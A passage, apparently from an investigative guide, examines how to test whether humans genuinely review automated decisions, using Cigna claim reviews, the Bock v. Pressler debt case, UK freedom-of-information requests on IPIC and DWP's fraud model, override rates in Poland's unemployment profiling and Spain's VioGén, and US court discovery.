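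The score also doesn't show how long a doctor spent on each case. Cigna said the score measured the share of a doctor's time spent on medical decisions rather than meetings or training. A doctor could have scored 70% by taking exactly four minutes per prior authorization and spending the rest of the month in meetings, or by skipping every meeting and taking 5.7 minutes per case.

Day's managers treated her low score as a sign that she was too slow. In October 2020 they put her on a plan that required her to reach at least 70%, slightly below the median for medical directors, and warned that she could lose her job. Cigna said it used the dashboard mainly to plan staffing, though managers might discuss it with a doctor whose results were very different from colleagues'. But Day's boss had told her in a 2019 email that the number of cases was a factor in raises, bonuses and stock awards. Cigna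 says pay does not depend on handle times or denials.

Day said she used the extra time to read the records and found mistakes by the nurses who prepared the cases. One nurse had recommended refusing an ultrasound of the neck when the injury was to the hip. Another had entered a mother's name in place of her newborn's on a request for an epilepsy evaluation. In one appeal, Cigna had refused a test for a patient who supposedly had a sexually transmitted disease, but Day worked out that the patient had toenail fungus. According to Day and another former medical director, some colleagues kept up by pasting in the nurse's denial wording, which people at Cigna called "click and close". The company said it had never heard the term and would not tolerate the practice.

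Cigna also argued that pressure for speed could not encourage denials, because approving everything would be faster. It said denials need closer review and sometimes a letter or a phone call. An anonymous former medical director said denials were faster, because the nurses had already supplied the wording. If so, the quickest option is to agree with whatever the nurse recommends. Day mostly received cases that nurses had flagged for denial or were unsure about, so time pressure would have favoured denials in her queue even if nobody at Cigna intended it.

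### Four seconds for a lawsuit

The timing evidence in *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler*, a New Jersey debt collection case, is better than that in either Cigna story because it came from the firm's own records and neither side disputed it.

In October 2011 the law firm Pressler and Pressler sued Daniel Bock for about $8,000 of credit card debt, on behalf of a company that had bought the debt from his bank. Computers and non-lawyers did nearly all the preparation. They checked that Bock was alive, had a valid address and was not bankrupt, then filled in a standard complaint. Ralph Gulko, the firm's lawyer for such cases, saw the complaint on one monitor and a summary of the debt, with any warnings from earlier checks, on another. If he was satisfied, he typed "GD", for "good", and the system added his signature and sent the complaint for filing.

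According to the computer records, Bock's file was open for four seconds. Gulko reviewed 673 complaints that day, approving 663 and rejecting 10. Without the records, dividing an eight-hour day by 673 would have given an estimate of up to 43 seconds per complaint, more than ten times the time recorded for Bock's. If each complaint took four seconds, Gulko got through all of them in about 45 minutes.

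Bock sued the firm under a federal law that bars debt collectors from making misleading statements. He argued that a lawyer's signature implied that a lawyer had properly looked into the case. McNulty (2014), the federal judge in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*, agreed. He held that before signing a complaint, a lawyer must draft it or review it carefully, and make a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. He wrote that reasonable people could disagree about how much review was enough, but "a four-second scan is not it".

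Judge McNulty also considered that nobody at the firm had looked at Bock's credit card agreement or the document that transferred the debt to the firm's client, although the complaint asserted that the client owned the account. He added that the four-second review might have mattered less if Gulko had otherwise learned what those documents contained. Gulko hadn't, and checks by staff and software could not replace a lawyer's own judgment.

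Gulko's 10 rejections suggest that he was looking at the screen. Four seconds may be enough to notice a bankruptcy warning or to compare two names and an amount, but that is a much less thorough check than his signature implied. Cigna's directors might likewise have occasionally spotted something odd in a batch, but that would not amount to judging whether each patient needed the test.

The firm appealed. Two federal agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Federal Trade Commission, filed a brief arguing that four seconds was not enough "under any conceivable standard", as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015) reported. While the appeal was pending, the Supreme Court ruled in another case on what harm a person must suffer before suing in federal court. In July 2016 the appeals court set aside Bock's judgment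 without deciding whether four seconds was enough, and asked the trial judge to decide whether Bock had suffered such harm. McNulty (2017), in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP*, found that he had and reinstated the judgment. The two sides had already agreed on damages of $1,000, the most the statute allowed without proof of a loss.

### What the clock can miss

A system may record too little review time if its timer starts late. Suppose a doctor spends ten minutes reading a summary of 50 claims, then selects them all and takes 10 seconds to submit the denials. A system that times only the last step would record 0.2 seconds per claim, when the doctor had spent about 12. Dividing working hours by cases avoids this mistake because it includes all the reviewer's time, logged or not. Dopke's 121,000 denials would make 2,420 batches of 50. Ten minutes of reading for each batch would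 have taken 403 hours, more than the 320 hours in 40 eight-hour days.

Neither method measures the time other people spent on a case. If a nurse spent half an hour on a file before a doctor signed it in 10 seconds, somebody did read it, even though the insurer had promised a doctor's decision. This matters for the prior authorizations that Day handled, because nurses had worked on them first. It matters less for PxDx if Muney was right that no nurse saw those claims.

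Some work also covers many cases at once. A medical director could spend an hour judging whether Cigna's vitamin D policy is medically sound, then apply it to 3,000 claims without looking at any of them. The average would be 1.2 seconds per claim, even though the director spent the whole hour on the policy and never considered an individual patient.

Timing errors can also make reviews look longer. If a doctor signs 99 claims in one second each and leaves the hundredth open during a 45-minute lunch, the average is 28 seconds but the median is one second. Investigators should therefore ask for the time spent on every case, along with a record of which files the reviewer opened and how many claims were in each batch.

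Even an accurate log of four minutes spent on a case doesn't show that a doctor read the file. Day corrected the nurse who had confused a hip with a neck, which is better evidence that Day read the file, however long she took.

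## Freedom-of-information requests

Reporters needed a leak to examine Cigna's scorecards, but public bodies must release many of their records to anyone who asks. A freedom-of-information request is a legal demand for these records, and the person making it needs neither a source inside the organisation nor a case of their own. In the UK, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives public authorities 20 working days to respond. Requests have produced training manuals for an immigration enforcement tool at the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, and a fairness analysis of a fraud model at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system. Both departments say that people, not software, make the decisions.

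### Which records to ask for

An official can answer a general question about human oversight with a policy statement, such as "a caseworker always makes the decision". That asserts only that a person was involved. Requests for working documents can test much more:

- Impact assessments, in which an organisation sets out what personal data a system uses, the risks to people and the controls on those risks.
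- Staff guidance and training materials, which show what managers expect a reviewer to do with a recommendation.
- Screenshots of the review screen, which show what the reviewer sees and how much work each choice takes.
- Fairness analyses, which compare how often the software picks out people from different groups.
- Counts of accepted and rejected recommendations, like those that exist for Polish job centres, and the results of any checks on reviewers.

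Some requesters also ask for the source code, which is usually harder to get.

Officials have a more practical reason to describe the process accurately in staff guidance than in public policy statements, because mistakes in the guidance lead to mishandled cases. The design of the screen matters even more. A department may tell caseworkers once, in training, to think independently, but if the software requires them to justify only their disagreements, they meet that requirement in every case.

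The wording of a request also affects the answer. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, studied 51 requests sent to DWP since 2018 about its automated fraud detection. Many requesters took their terms from the press or from a sentence in DWP's annual report, and asked about "robots" or "artificial intelligence software". Both requesters and officials used "data matching", "machine learning" and "AI" loosely. An official who reads a question about "robots" literally can truthfully reply that the department has none, even though it uses automated fraud detection.

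### Refusals, redactions and appeals

DWP answered seven of the 51 requests in full and 24 in part. An authority that grants part of a request can release a document with passages blacked out. The Act lists many grounds for refusal, from national security to trade secrets, and an authority can also refuse a request that would cost too much to answer. DWP most often cited section 31, which protects law enforcement, arguing that fraudsters could use the information to get round its checks.

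A dissatisfied requester first asks for an internal review, in which a second official at the same authority reconsiders the answer. The requester can then complain to the ICO, which enforces both freedom of information and data protection law. Either side can appeal its decision to a tribunal.

When an authority refuses a request under section 31, the ICO asks whether the feared harm concerns the interest that the exemption protects, whether disclosure would cause it, and whether it is at least likely. If so, the ICO weighs the public interest, and the authority must release the information if the arguments are equal. In practice the authority has an advantage, because it can show the ICO the withheld passages and explain the danger privately, while the requester has to argue about text they have never seen.

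Other exemptions can block the records most likely to show how humans reviewed decisions. In June 2026 the regulator let the Home Office withhold its evaluation of pilot tests of AI tools for processing asylum applications (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The department had relied on the exemptions for policy still in development and for information supplied in confidence. Such an evaluation could well record how staff used the tools. The case for the policy exemption usually weakens once ministers have decided on the policy, so a requester may do better by asking again later.

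In 2019 Chai Patel of the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants asked for an unpublished assessment of how the scheme for EU citizens living in the UK would affect different groups. The Information Rights Tribunal allowed an appeal in part, ruling differently on some paragraphs of the document than on the rest.

In four of the cases that Currie and Spring studied, DWP released documents only after a complaint to the ICO. Other people who had asked for the same information but did not complain did not receive the documents. A refusal may therefore reflect the requester's persistence as well as the sensitivity of the documents. The study covers only requests sent through the public website WhatDoTheyKnow, so DWP's overall disclosure record could be better or worse.

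That website also lets people combine what others have obtained. Currie and Spring pieced together 44 internal documents, including one that DWP had released in several versions with different redactions. By comparing versions, a reader can sometimes recover a passage that one official redacted and another did not.

### IPIC, the Home Office's immigration tool

IPIC (Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases) applies rules to immigration records, recommends what officials might do next about a person, and ranks the results by priority. A member of staff then accepts or rejects each recommendation.

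The campaign group Privacy International spent a year trying to find out more. Its account closely matches the case in *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), in which the regulator, the ICO, decided an unnamed person's complaint. That person asked the Home Office on 18 October 2023 for the latest impact assessment, all training materials and the information that caseworkers see alongside a recommendation. Within three weeks the department answered some questions and sent a redacted impact assessment, but refused to release the training materials. It stood by the refusal after an internal review. The requester complained in May 2024, and the ICO had to use its legal powers to make the department respond. On 1 October the Home Office released redacted user guides and more of the impact assessment.

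In November the regulator ruled that the department could keep the remaining redactions, but the complaint had already got the guides released.

According to Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain why if they reject a recommendation, but not if they accept it. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group argued that officials with targets and backlogs might rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them was much less work.

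Suppose accepting a recommendation takes five seconds and rejecting one takes two minutes because it requires an explanation. Accepting 100 recommendations unread would take just over eight minutes. If 20 of them are wrong and the caseworker rejects those, the batch would take about 47 minutes, not counting the time needed to spot the errors. A caseworker who is sure a recommendation is wrong may still reject it, but the extra work is more likely to sway someone who is unsure or who would have to open another file to find out.

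The rule also affects what an investigator can find later. The reason given for a rejection shows what the caseworker noticed, but an acceptance without a reason looks the same whether the caseworker studied the file for ten minutes or never opened it.

The Home Office has some reasonable answers. It told the ICO that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. Privacy International's point about workload could still hold, because a target for the number of cases handled would also reward the quicker choice. The department added that accepting a recommendation has no effect until someone enters the action in the main casework system. If the same caseworker has to do this, accepting could take longer overall than rejecting, though the caseworker could enter the action without checking whether it is right.

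The Home Office also has good reason to ask staff why they reject recommendations, since the answers show developers which rules misfire. It could learn this without favouring agreement if it asked for a short reason for each acceptance too. The longer period for changing a rejection gives managers more time to reverse it, but it might also reassure a nervous caseworker that rejecting a recommendation is safe.

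The two sides also disagreed about what IPIC is for. The requester had asked whether the department used it for decisions on visa applications, removal directions and immigration bail, and the Home Office said no. But according to Privacy International, the training materials mentioned recommendations about bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens. The Home Office replied that the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take next, and never whether to grant or refuse anything. It also insisted on reading the request literally, and said immigration work included many processes the requester had not listed. An open question, such as "list every type of recommendation that IPIC can make", would have left less room for this answer, though the department might have refused it under section 31.

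The ICO sided with the Home Office. It accepted that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and cited the user guides as evidence that a person reviews the recommendations. The guides are good evidence that the process includes a review step, but they can't show how staff carry it out. The ICO didn't need to know that to decide whether the department could withhold a few passages. The Home Office also described an annual check on random samples of data from its rules. As described, this would test the data and the rules, but not whether caseworkers were accepting recommendations unread.

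In August 2025 Privacy International used the disclosures in a second complaint to the same regulator, this time under data protection law. It covered IPIC and a tool for reviewing the electronic tagging of migrants. *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* alleges that unclear guidance and "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that some decisions may be solely automated in breach of Article 22. According to *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, the group attached manuals for caseworkers and managers, training guides and forms for reviewing tagging decisions. These documents are much better evidence of how the tools were designed than of how any particular decision was made.

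### DWP's model for benefit advances

People who claim Universal Credit, the UK's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first payment. DWP's transparency record *Universal Credit Advances Model* describes a machine-learning model that scores these requests for fraud risk before payment. The model sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them. An impact assessment for the model, which the ICO has published online, cites a count of 97,780 suspected fraudulent advances by the end of 2019. DWP estimated their possible value at £98 million to £147 million.

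In February 2024 DWP carried out a fairness analysis, and it later released the 11-page document to Public Law Project under freedom-of-information rules. The department found statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in what happened to them afterwards. It did not analyse race, sex, sexual orientation or religion. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, redactions hid which age groups the model was more likely to wrongly pick out and how its treatment of nationalities differed. Officials said this was to stop people from gaming the system.

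DWP concluded that there were no immediate concerns of unfair treatment, partly because "it is always a human" who decides, using all the available information. It made the same argument about the characteristics it hadn't analysed. Its conclusions therefore depended heavily on the human reviewers, but the analysis did not mention automation bias. Computer Weekly asked the department whether it had assessed this bias and had received no reply by publication.

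After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, the department promised to publish its analysis of bias, as reported in Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. The resulting assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers the year to March 2025 and gives the kind of figures officials had previously blacked out. In the table, 1 means that a group's requests were as likely as the comparison group's to be referred, or to be refused after a referral.

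| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood of refusal once referred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
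| People reporting an illness | People not reporting one | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49.24 is less significant than it looks, because people over 65 made up only 0.1% of the data. The results for people aged 55 to 65 are more informative. The model was almost three times as likely to refer their requests as those of people aged 35 to 44, but reviewers were much less likely to refuse the older group's requests. DWP acknowledged that the model was working less well than expected for some groups and said it would retrain it.

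Judging by these ratios, reviewers were free to disagree with the model and often did. If they had refused every request the model referred, the last column would contain only 1s. Even if they refused every referred request from single claimants, they would have refused only about 24% of those from couples. Likewise, the refusal rate for people aged 25 to 34 can't exceed 100%, so the rate was at most about 82% for those aged 35 to 44 and about 48% for those aged 55 to 65.

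This rules out blanket rubber-stamping, but reviewers could have produced the same pattern with a crude habit, such as routinely approving couples. The ratios also don't usefully limit the possible refusal rate for young single claimants, and reviewers may have refused nearly all of those the model referred. The department could settle this by publishing the refusal rates. In a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, it said that staff had rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over three years. Readers can't calculate an override rate from this without knowing how many requests the model referred. Staff would have refused 70% of 10,000 referrals, but only 10% of 70,000.

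DWP does take a sensible precaution against automation bias. It doesn't show reviewers a risk score or tell them that a case came from the model, so they can't simply copy the model's answer. It also mixes in randomly chosen requests that the model rated as low risk. How well this works depends partly on how many low-risk requests are in the queue, which DWP did not disclose. If there are few, reviewers may learn to treat every case as suspicious.

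The published analysis doesn't test whether the reviewers were right. DWP counts a referral as correct if a reviewer refused the advance. Suppose the model refers 100 requests, of which 30 are fraudulent, and the reviewer refuses those 30 along with 15 honest ones. DWP would count the model as right 45 times, so the reviewer's 15 mistakes make the software look better. Such mistakes could also affect the comparison between nationalities. The model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals, and reviewers refused the two groups at almost the same rate. That could mean that the model had found a real difference in risk, or that the model and the reviewers were both too suspicious of foreign claimants.

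The department also reported that the model was 2.9 times as effective as random selection, which it again measured by counting human refusals. A test of the human safeguard would give a sample of refused requests to a second reviewer who didn't know the first decision, or check them later against better evidence. DWP's assessment includes no such test. Flagged requests that staff went on to approve typically took one day longer to pay, but this is weak evidence of how long staff spent reviewing them, because a request can wait overnight for a review that takes 30 seconds.

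DWP's openness has been uneven since then. In July 2025, the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that it had obtained more fairness analyses, including some for pilot tools, but that the department was withholding information it had previously disclosed and had treated even the names of programming languages as too sensitive to release.

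The group's head of research, Jake Hurfurt, has also been trying to obtain the department's impact assessments. *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* sets out DWP's reasons for withholding them. DWP argued that the documents describe its data and techniques, how it interprets the model, the business process and the controls on risk, and that this detail would help criminals. The argument is strongest for the data. A fraudster who knows which details raise a risk score can change them, and might also benefit from knowing which documents a reviewer checks. It is harder to see how anyone could exploit test results showing whether reviewers catch the model's mistakes.

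### What requests cannot show

Freedom-of-information laws usually cover public bodies but not private companies, so a patient could not have used one to make Cigna release its dashboards or naviHealth its performance targets. Requesters can sometimes ask a public agency for documents an insurer has filed with it, but the agency may refuse in order to protect trade secrets, and it will rarely hold records such as a log of which files a doctor opened.

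Requests also cover only information that already exists. If a department has never counted how often its reviewers disagree with the software, the law doesn't generally require it to carry out a study. A reply that it holds no such information may mean that nobody measured the disagreement or that the department files the figures under another name, so it doesn't show that the reviewers always agreed. But if the department has been citing human review as its main safeguard, the reply suggests that the department doesn't know how well that safeguard works.

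Investigators should also check whether anyone has requested the number of recommendations that staff accepted and rejected. The 2023 request about IPIC covered training, testing and the information on the caseworker's screen, but not these figures. Staff accept or reject recommendations inside the tool, so the Home Office may well have a record of their choices.

Manuals and impact assessments describe how a process should work, but a caseworker may be more or less careful than the manual requires. Case files could show what caseworkers do in practice, but authorities normally withhold other people's files as personal information. Claimants can use data protection law to request the data an organisation holds about them, which may include the notes on their case and sometimes a record of who opened the file and when.

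## How often reviewers overruled the machine

If an organisation releases counts of accepted and rejected recommendations, investigators can calculate its override rate, the share of cases in which the human reviewer rejects the software's recommendation. The rate covers all reviewed cases, including those of people who never complained or appealed.

Green (2021) observes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requirements for human oversight have become central to efforts to regulate government algorithms. Investigators therefore have good reason to want the override rate, which shows how often that oversight changes a decision. The rate may also matter in court, as the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores suggests.

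A very low rate can mean that reviewers barely checked the software's decisions, or that they checked carefully and the software was nearly always right. In the case of Poland's system for sorting unemployed people, it was hard to tell which.

### Poland's three profiles

In May 2014 the Polish labour ministry introduced software that put each unemployed person into one of three "profiles" based on the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and a caseworker chose the other 16 from preset lists during an interview. The software gave each answer up to eight points, combined the points using a hidden formula and compared the result with fixed cut-offs.

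People in profile II could get the widest range of help, including training and subsidised jobs, but faced penalties if they did not cooperate. People in profile I could get help finding vacancies and a few other services. People in profile III could not join the regular programmes. They could join special ones, but 38% of local labour offices offered none, according to the Panoptykon Foundation's *E-government in the welfare state* (2016).

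Caseworkers could change the profile before approving it. Tarkowski, in *Poland*, cites official data showing that they did so in less than 1% of cases. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) puts the figure below 4%. Both figures can be true, and they may cover different periods, but the difference affects any estimate of how many mistakes staff could have caught.

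The staff often agreed with the tool, yet in an official evaluation 44% called it useless for their everyday work, as GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (2022), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska used interviews, documents and statistics to study why staff who criticised the algorithm were still reluctant to overrule it. They found that the reasons lay partly in policy and in how the offices were run.

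The rules made it harder for caseworkers to disagree with the software than to agree with it. They had to justify a profile only if it differed from the software's recommendation, as with the Home Office's IPIC tool. They could make changes only in exceptional circumstances, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, and did not know the criteria behind the result. A caseworker who sensed that a profile was wrong might therefore be unable to identify the error in the calculation.

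Staff also had official instructions to treat unemployed people with "limited trust", because they might lie to get the profile they wanted. That made an objection from the person concerned a weak reason to change a profile. Even moving someone into profile II might not have got them help. In 2011, before the reform, fewer than 13% of registered unemployed people got a place on any employment programme.

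Most earlier research on failed oversight had focused on reviewers' psychology, especially automation bias. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, used the Polish case to argue for studying the context in which reviewers work as well, and identified four kinds of influence: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The distinction matters in practice because training caseworkers to resist automation bias would not have removed the extra work of disagreeing with the machine.

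### Disagreement that leaves no trace

The Polish rate also misses some human judgement. Caseworkers sometimes chose their answers to the questionnaire so that the software would produce the profile they wanted, and the system would then record that they had accepted its recommendation.

This didn't necessarily require lying. One question allowed only one answer for the person's main reason for registering. Registration brought free public health insurance, so someone might well have wanted both the insurance and help finding work. The ministry's handbook treated wanting help finding a job as the right motivation. A caseworker could honestly record either reason, and one who chose with the result in mind had probably thought more about the case than a colleague who clicked through the form.

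Investigators could look for this by comparing the answers different caseworkers recorded for similar people, or by asking for a log of answers staff changed before approving a profile. Neither method is conclusive. A caseworker may correct an answer because they misheard it.

A single national rate also hides differences between reviewers. GISWatch reports that many staff let the computer decide, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. Suppose 100 caseworkers handle 100 people each. If 90 never change a profile and the other ten change 10% of theirs, the overall rate is 1%, but 9,000 of the 10,000 people had a reviewer who never changed a profile. Rates for individual caseworkers, or at least for each office, would show this. The digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation (2016) collected statistics from 100 labour offices and interviewed officials and unemployed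 people for a 2015 report on the system.

### The missing error rate

In 10,000 cases, an override rate of 1% means 100 overrides. If the software is wrong in 5% of cases, it makes 500 mistakes, and reviewers corrected at most 20% of them. If it is wrong in 2%, it makes 200 mistakes, and the same 100 overrides could mean that reviewers caught half. The general rule is:

*share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ software's error rate*

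The table applies this to several override rates, including the two upper limits for Poland.

| Override rate | Software wrong in 2% of cases | Wrong in 5% | Wrong in 10% | Wrong in 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | At most 50% caught | At most 20% | At most 10% | At most 5% |
| 4% | Up to all | At most 80% | At most 40% | At most 20% |
| 5% | Up to all | Up to all | At most 50% | At most 25% |

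These are maximums because reviewers can also overrule the software when it is right. Suppose the software makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 cases and a caseworker changes 100 results at random. On average, the caseworker will change five wrong results and 95 correct ones. Even if all five wrong results are corrected, the number of wrong decisions rises from 500 to 590. With three profiles to choose from, a caseworker can also replace one wrong answer with another.

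An override rate is weak evidence of the quality of review without an independent estimate of how often the software is wrong. Reversal rates on appeal can't simply serve as that estimate, because people who appeal differ from those who don't. A better estimate would come from having qualified people decide a random sample of cases afresh, without seeing the software's answer.

In Poland, even that would have been difficult, because nobody had clearly defined a right answer. By law, a profile was supposed to suit the person's needs. But Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur found that the ministry had tuned the formula to put 20% of people in profile I, 60% in profile II and 20% in profile III. It had done no statistical analysis of people's needs or chances of finding work. In 2015 it quietly changed the target shares to 15%, 70% and 15%. According to an estimate in an internal document, this would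 affect the profiles of more than 10% of unemployed people.

That estimate allows a rough calculation of how many mistakes caseworkers could have caught. If each person has one suitable profile, at least one formula is wrong whenever the old and new formulas disagree. If they disagree on 10% of people, the worse formula must be wrong about at least 5%. Caseworkers using it would have caught less than 20% of its mistakes with an override rate below 1%, but could have caught almost 80% with a rate just under 4%.

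The calculation depends on the assumption that each person has one suitable profile, but the law left the boundaries between profiles vague, and some people could reasonably have gone into either of two. The published override rates also may not apply equally to both formulas. Still, the ministry's own estimate makes it hard to argue that staff rarely intervened because the software was almost never wrong.

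The actual shares were far from both targets. According to statistics cited by the German research institute HIIG, 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. Caseworkers changed fewer than 4% of profiles, so recorded overrides could not have caused such a large shift. The answers caseworkers chose may have contributed, but people with good prospects may also have found work and left the register sooner.

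### How the Polish system ended

The low override rate did not end the system. In 2016 the Panoptykon Foundation obtained the questionnaire and its scoring through a freedom-of-information request, after an administrative court confirmed that the formula was public information. The same year, Poland's human rights commissioner, or ombudsman, challenged the system before the Constitutional Tribunal. According to Tarkowski, the challenge concerned the lack of a way to contest a profile and the legal basis for collecting personal data, not the automation itself.

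The Constitutional Tribunal ruled unanimously on 6 June 2018. According to the Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018), it struck down the provision that let the minister set the profiling rules by regulation, and gave the government 12 months before the provision lapsed. The judges held that parliament should have specified the personal data in a statute, but they upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile. The government stopped using the system in 2019.

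The ruling is therefore poor evidence that human review was nominal. Parliament could have met the Tribunal's objection by moving the list of data into a statute, and caseworkers could then have carried on approving profiles as before.

### Spain's risk scores

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will be attacked again. Officers answer questions about the case, such as whether the man has shown controlling behaviour, and the software returns a risk level. This level determines the woman's protection. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* describes measures ranging from occasional discreet checks to an alarm button. The legal scholar Morondo Taramundi calls the system "semi-automated".

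Officers keep the automatic score in 95% of cases, according to Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*. Eticas, which audits algorithms, concluded that this amounts to leaving the decision to an algorithm. It had offered the Spanish interior ministry a free, confidential internal audit, but the ministry did not act on the offer. In 2021 Eticas decided to carry out an external audit instead, with the Ana Bella Foundation.

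The 95% figure may be older than the audit. AlgorithmWatch attributes the same percentage to a 2014 study. If Eticas took the figure from that study, it describes what officers did at least seven years before the audit, and police practice could have changed a lot since.

The figure implies an override rate of about 5%, which is higher than Poland's, but that doesn't mean Spanish police reviewed cases more carefully. AlgorithmWatch says that officers can raise the score if they see a higher risk, and doesn't mention lowering it. If they can only raise it, they can correct only underestimates. Suppose the software underestimates the risk in 500 of 10,000 cases and overestimates it in 1,500. With 500 overrides, officers could correct every underestimate, including any that would leave a woman with too little protection, and still correct only a quarter of all errors.

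The error rate is harder to estimate here than in Poland because the police response changes the outcome. If an officer raises a low score and the extra protection prevents an attack, the records show that the woman was not harmed again. The software's original score then looks right and the officer's correction unnecessary.

The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that VioGén rated Lobna Hemid's risk as low in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the rating, and she went home without further protection. The authorities held her husband overnight and released him the next day. He killed her seven weeks later.

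Her death does not show whether an officer considered her case before accepting the score. Even a well-calibrated tool will give low ratings to some people who are later attacked. The Star also reports that VioGén has helped to reduce repeat attacks overall. To judge the review itself, investigators would need the officer's notes and the answers entered into the software, and would have to check whether those answers omitted anything Hemid had told the police.

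Eticas also reports that only 35% of women knew their risk score. The others had little chance to tell an officer that theirs looked too low.

### When the software is known to have erred

Investigators can learn much more if they know which of the software's answers were wrong. They can then compare how often reviewers overruled wrong answers with how often they overruled right ones.

A system might decide 10,000 cases, with 500 known mistakes, and reviewers might override 100 of its decisions. If all the overrides fall on mistakes, the reviewers overruled 20% of the wrong decisions and none of the right ones. If they chose cases at random, they overruled about 1% of each. The overall override rate is 1% either way, but only the first group of reviewers was responding to something in the cases.

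When a technical fault produces wrong scores, researchers can check whether reviewers overrule those scores more often than correct ones. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied such a fault in a US child-welfare screening tool in 2020, and found that staff did depart more often from the wrong scores. Reviewers who approved everything or overruled the tool at random could not have produced that difference, so it is good evidence that at least some of the staff were weighing the cases.

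Such a result is weaker evidence of how thorough the staff are. They may notice an absurd score but miss one that is only moderately wrong. They may also depart from wrong scores because they ignore the tool and decide from the file. That would still be real review of the person's case, although the tool would serve little purpose.

To repeat the test elsewhere, an investigator needs the score the reviewer saw, the corrected score and the reviewer's decision. The original score is the easiest to lose, because an organisation may overwrite it when fixing the fault. The cases with faulty scores also need to resemble the others. If a fault mostly affects families with long and complicated histories, staff might have overruled the software more often in those cases anyway.

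Poland's change of formula could have served a similar purpose. Some people whose answers would have put them in profile III under the old formula would have gone into profile II under the new one, with no change in their needs. A caseworker who accepted profile III for such people before the change and profile II afterwards was probably deferring to the formula. A caseworker who weighed their needs would have overruled one formula more often than the other. Case-level records from before and after the change would show which happened, as long as they included the answers as well as the final profile.

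### Raising the rate without improving review

An override rate becomes less informative once managers know that a regulator is watching it. The crudest response is to set a quota. Staff who must overrule 5% of recommendations can pick cases at random or choose borderline ones where a change will attract little attention.

A manager can also raise the rate by changing which cases count. Suppose reviewers overrule 100 of 10,000 recommendations, and all 100 are among the 2,000 difficult cases. If the organisation starts approving the other 8,000 automatically and leaves them out of the figures, the rate rises from 1% to 5%, even though reviewers still overrule the same 100. There may be good reasons to stop sending reviewers easy cases, but the higher rate isn't evidence that they have become more careful.

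The override rate also depends on what counts as an override. If correcting a misspelled address counts, a reviewer can have a respectable rate without ever questioning an outcome. Worse software will also raise the rate. If an update adds 200 obviously wrong recommendations to a queue of 10,000 and staff reject all of them, the rate rises by about two percentage points, even if they approve everything else without reading it. An update that removes common mistakes can lower the rate without making anyone less attentive.

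Investigators should also ask whether reviewers overruled the software's approvals or its refusals. A benefits agency might present a 10% override rate as proof that staff protect claimants from mistakes. If nearly all of those overrides turned approvals into refusals, the review helped very few of the people whom the software had refused.

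## Court discovery and sworn testimony

A private insurer can usually keep its override rates and access logs private until somebody sues. If a US lawsuit survives early attempts to dismiss it, it enters discovery, where each side can make the other hand over documents and answer questions. Patients' lawyers can then ask for internal messages, the names of the people who handled a case, and depositions, in which witnesses answer questions under oath before trial. Unlike reporters, who depend on what people are willing to leak or tell them, litigants can ask a judge to order a company to comply and to penalise it if it doesn't.

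Patients have used court discovery against UnitedHealth over nH Predict and against Cigna over PxDx, but the public has seen little of what their lawyers have obtained.

### The tools and their limits

A document request can cover emails, training manuals, spreadsheets and logs. Interrogatories are written questions that the other side must answer under oath. A request for admission requires the opponent to respond to one precise statement, such as "medical directors could open the nH Predict report". Under the federal rules, an opponent who doesn't reply in time has admitted the statement.

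Judges limit how much discovery each side can conduct. In the UnitedHealth case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2025) allows each side 50 document requests, 30 requests for admission and 120 hours of depositions, not counting experts. A federal deposition normally lasts at most seven hours, so 120 hours allows about 17 full-length depositions. UnitedHealth has more than 2,000 medical directors and care coordinators, so the patients' lawyers can question only a small fraction of them.

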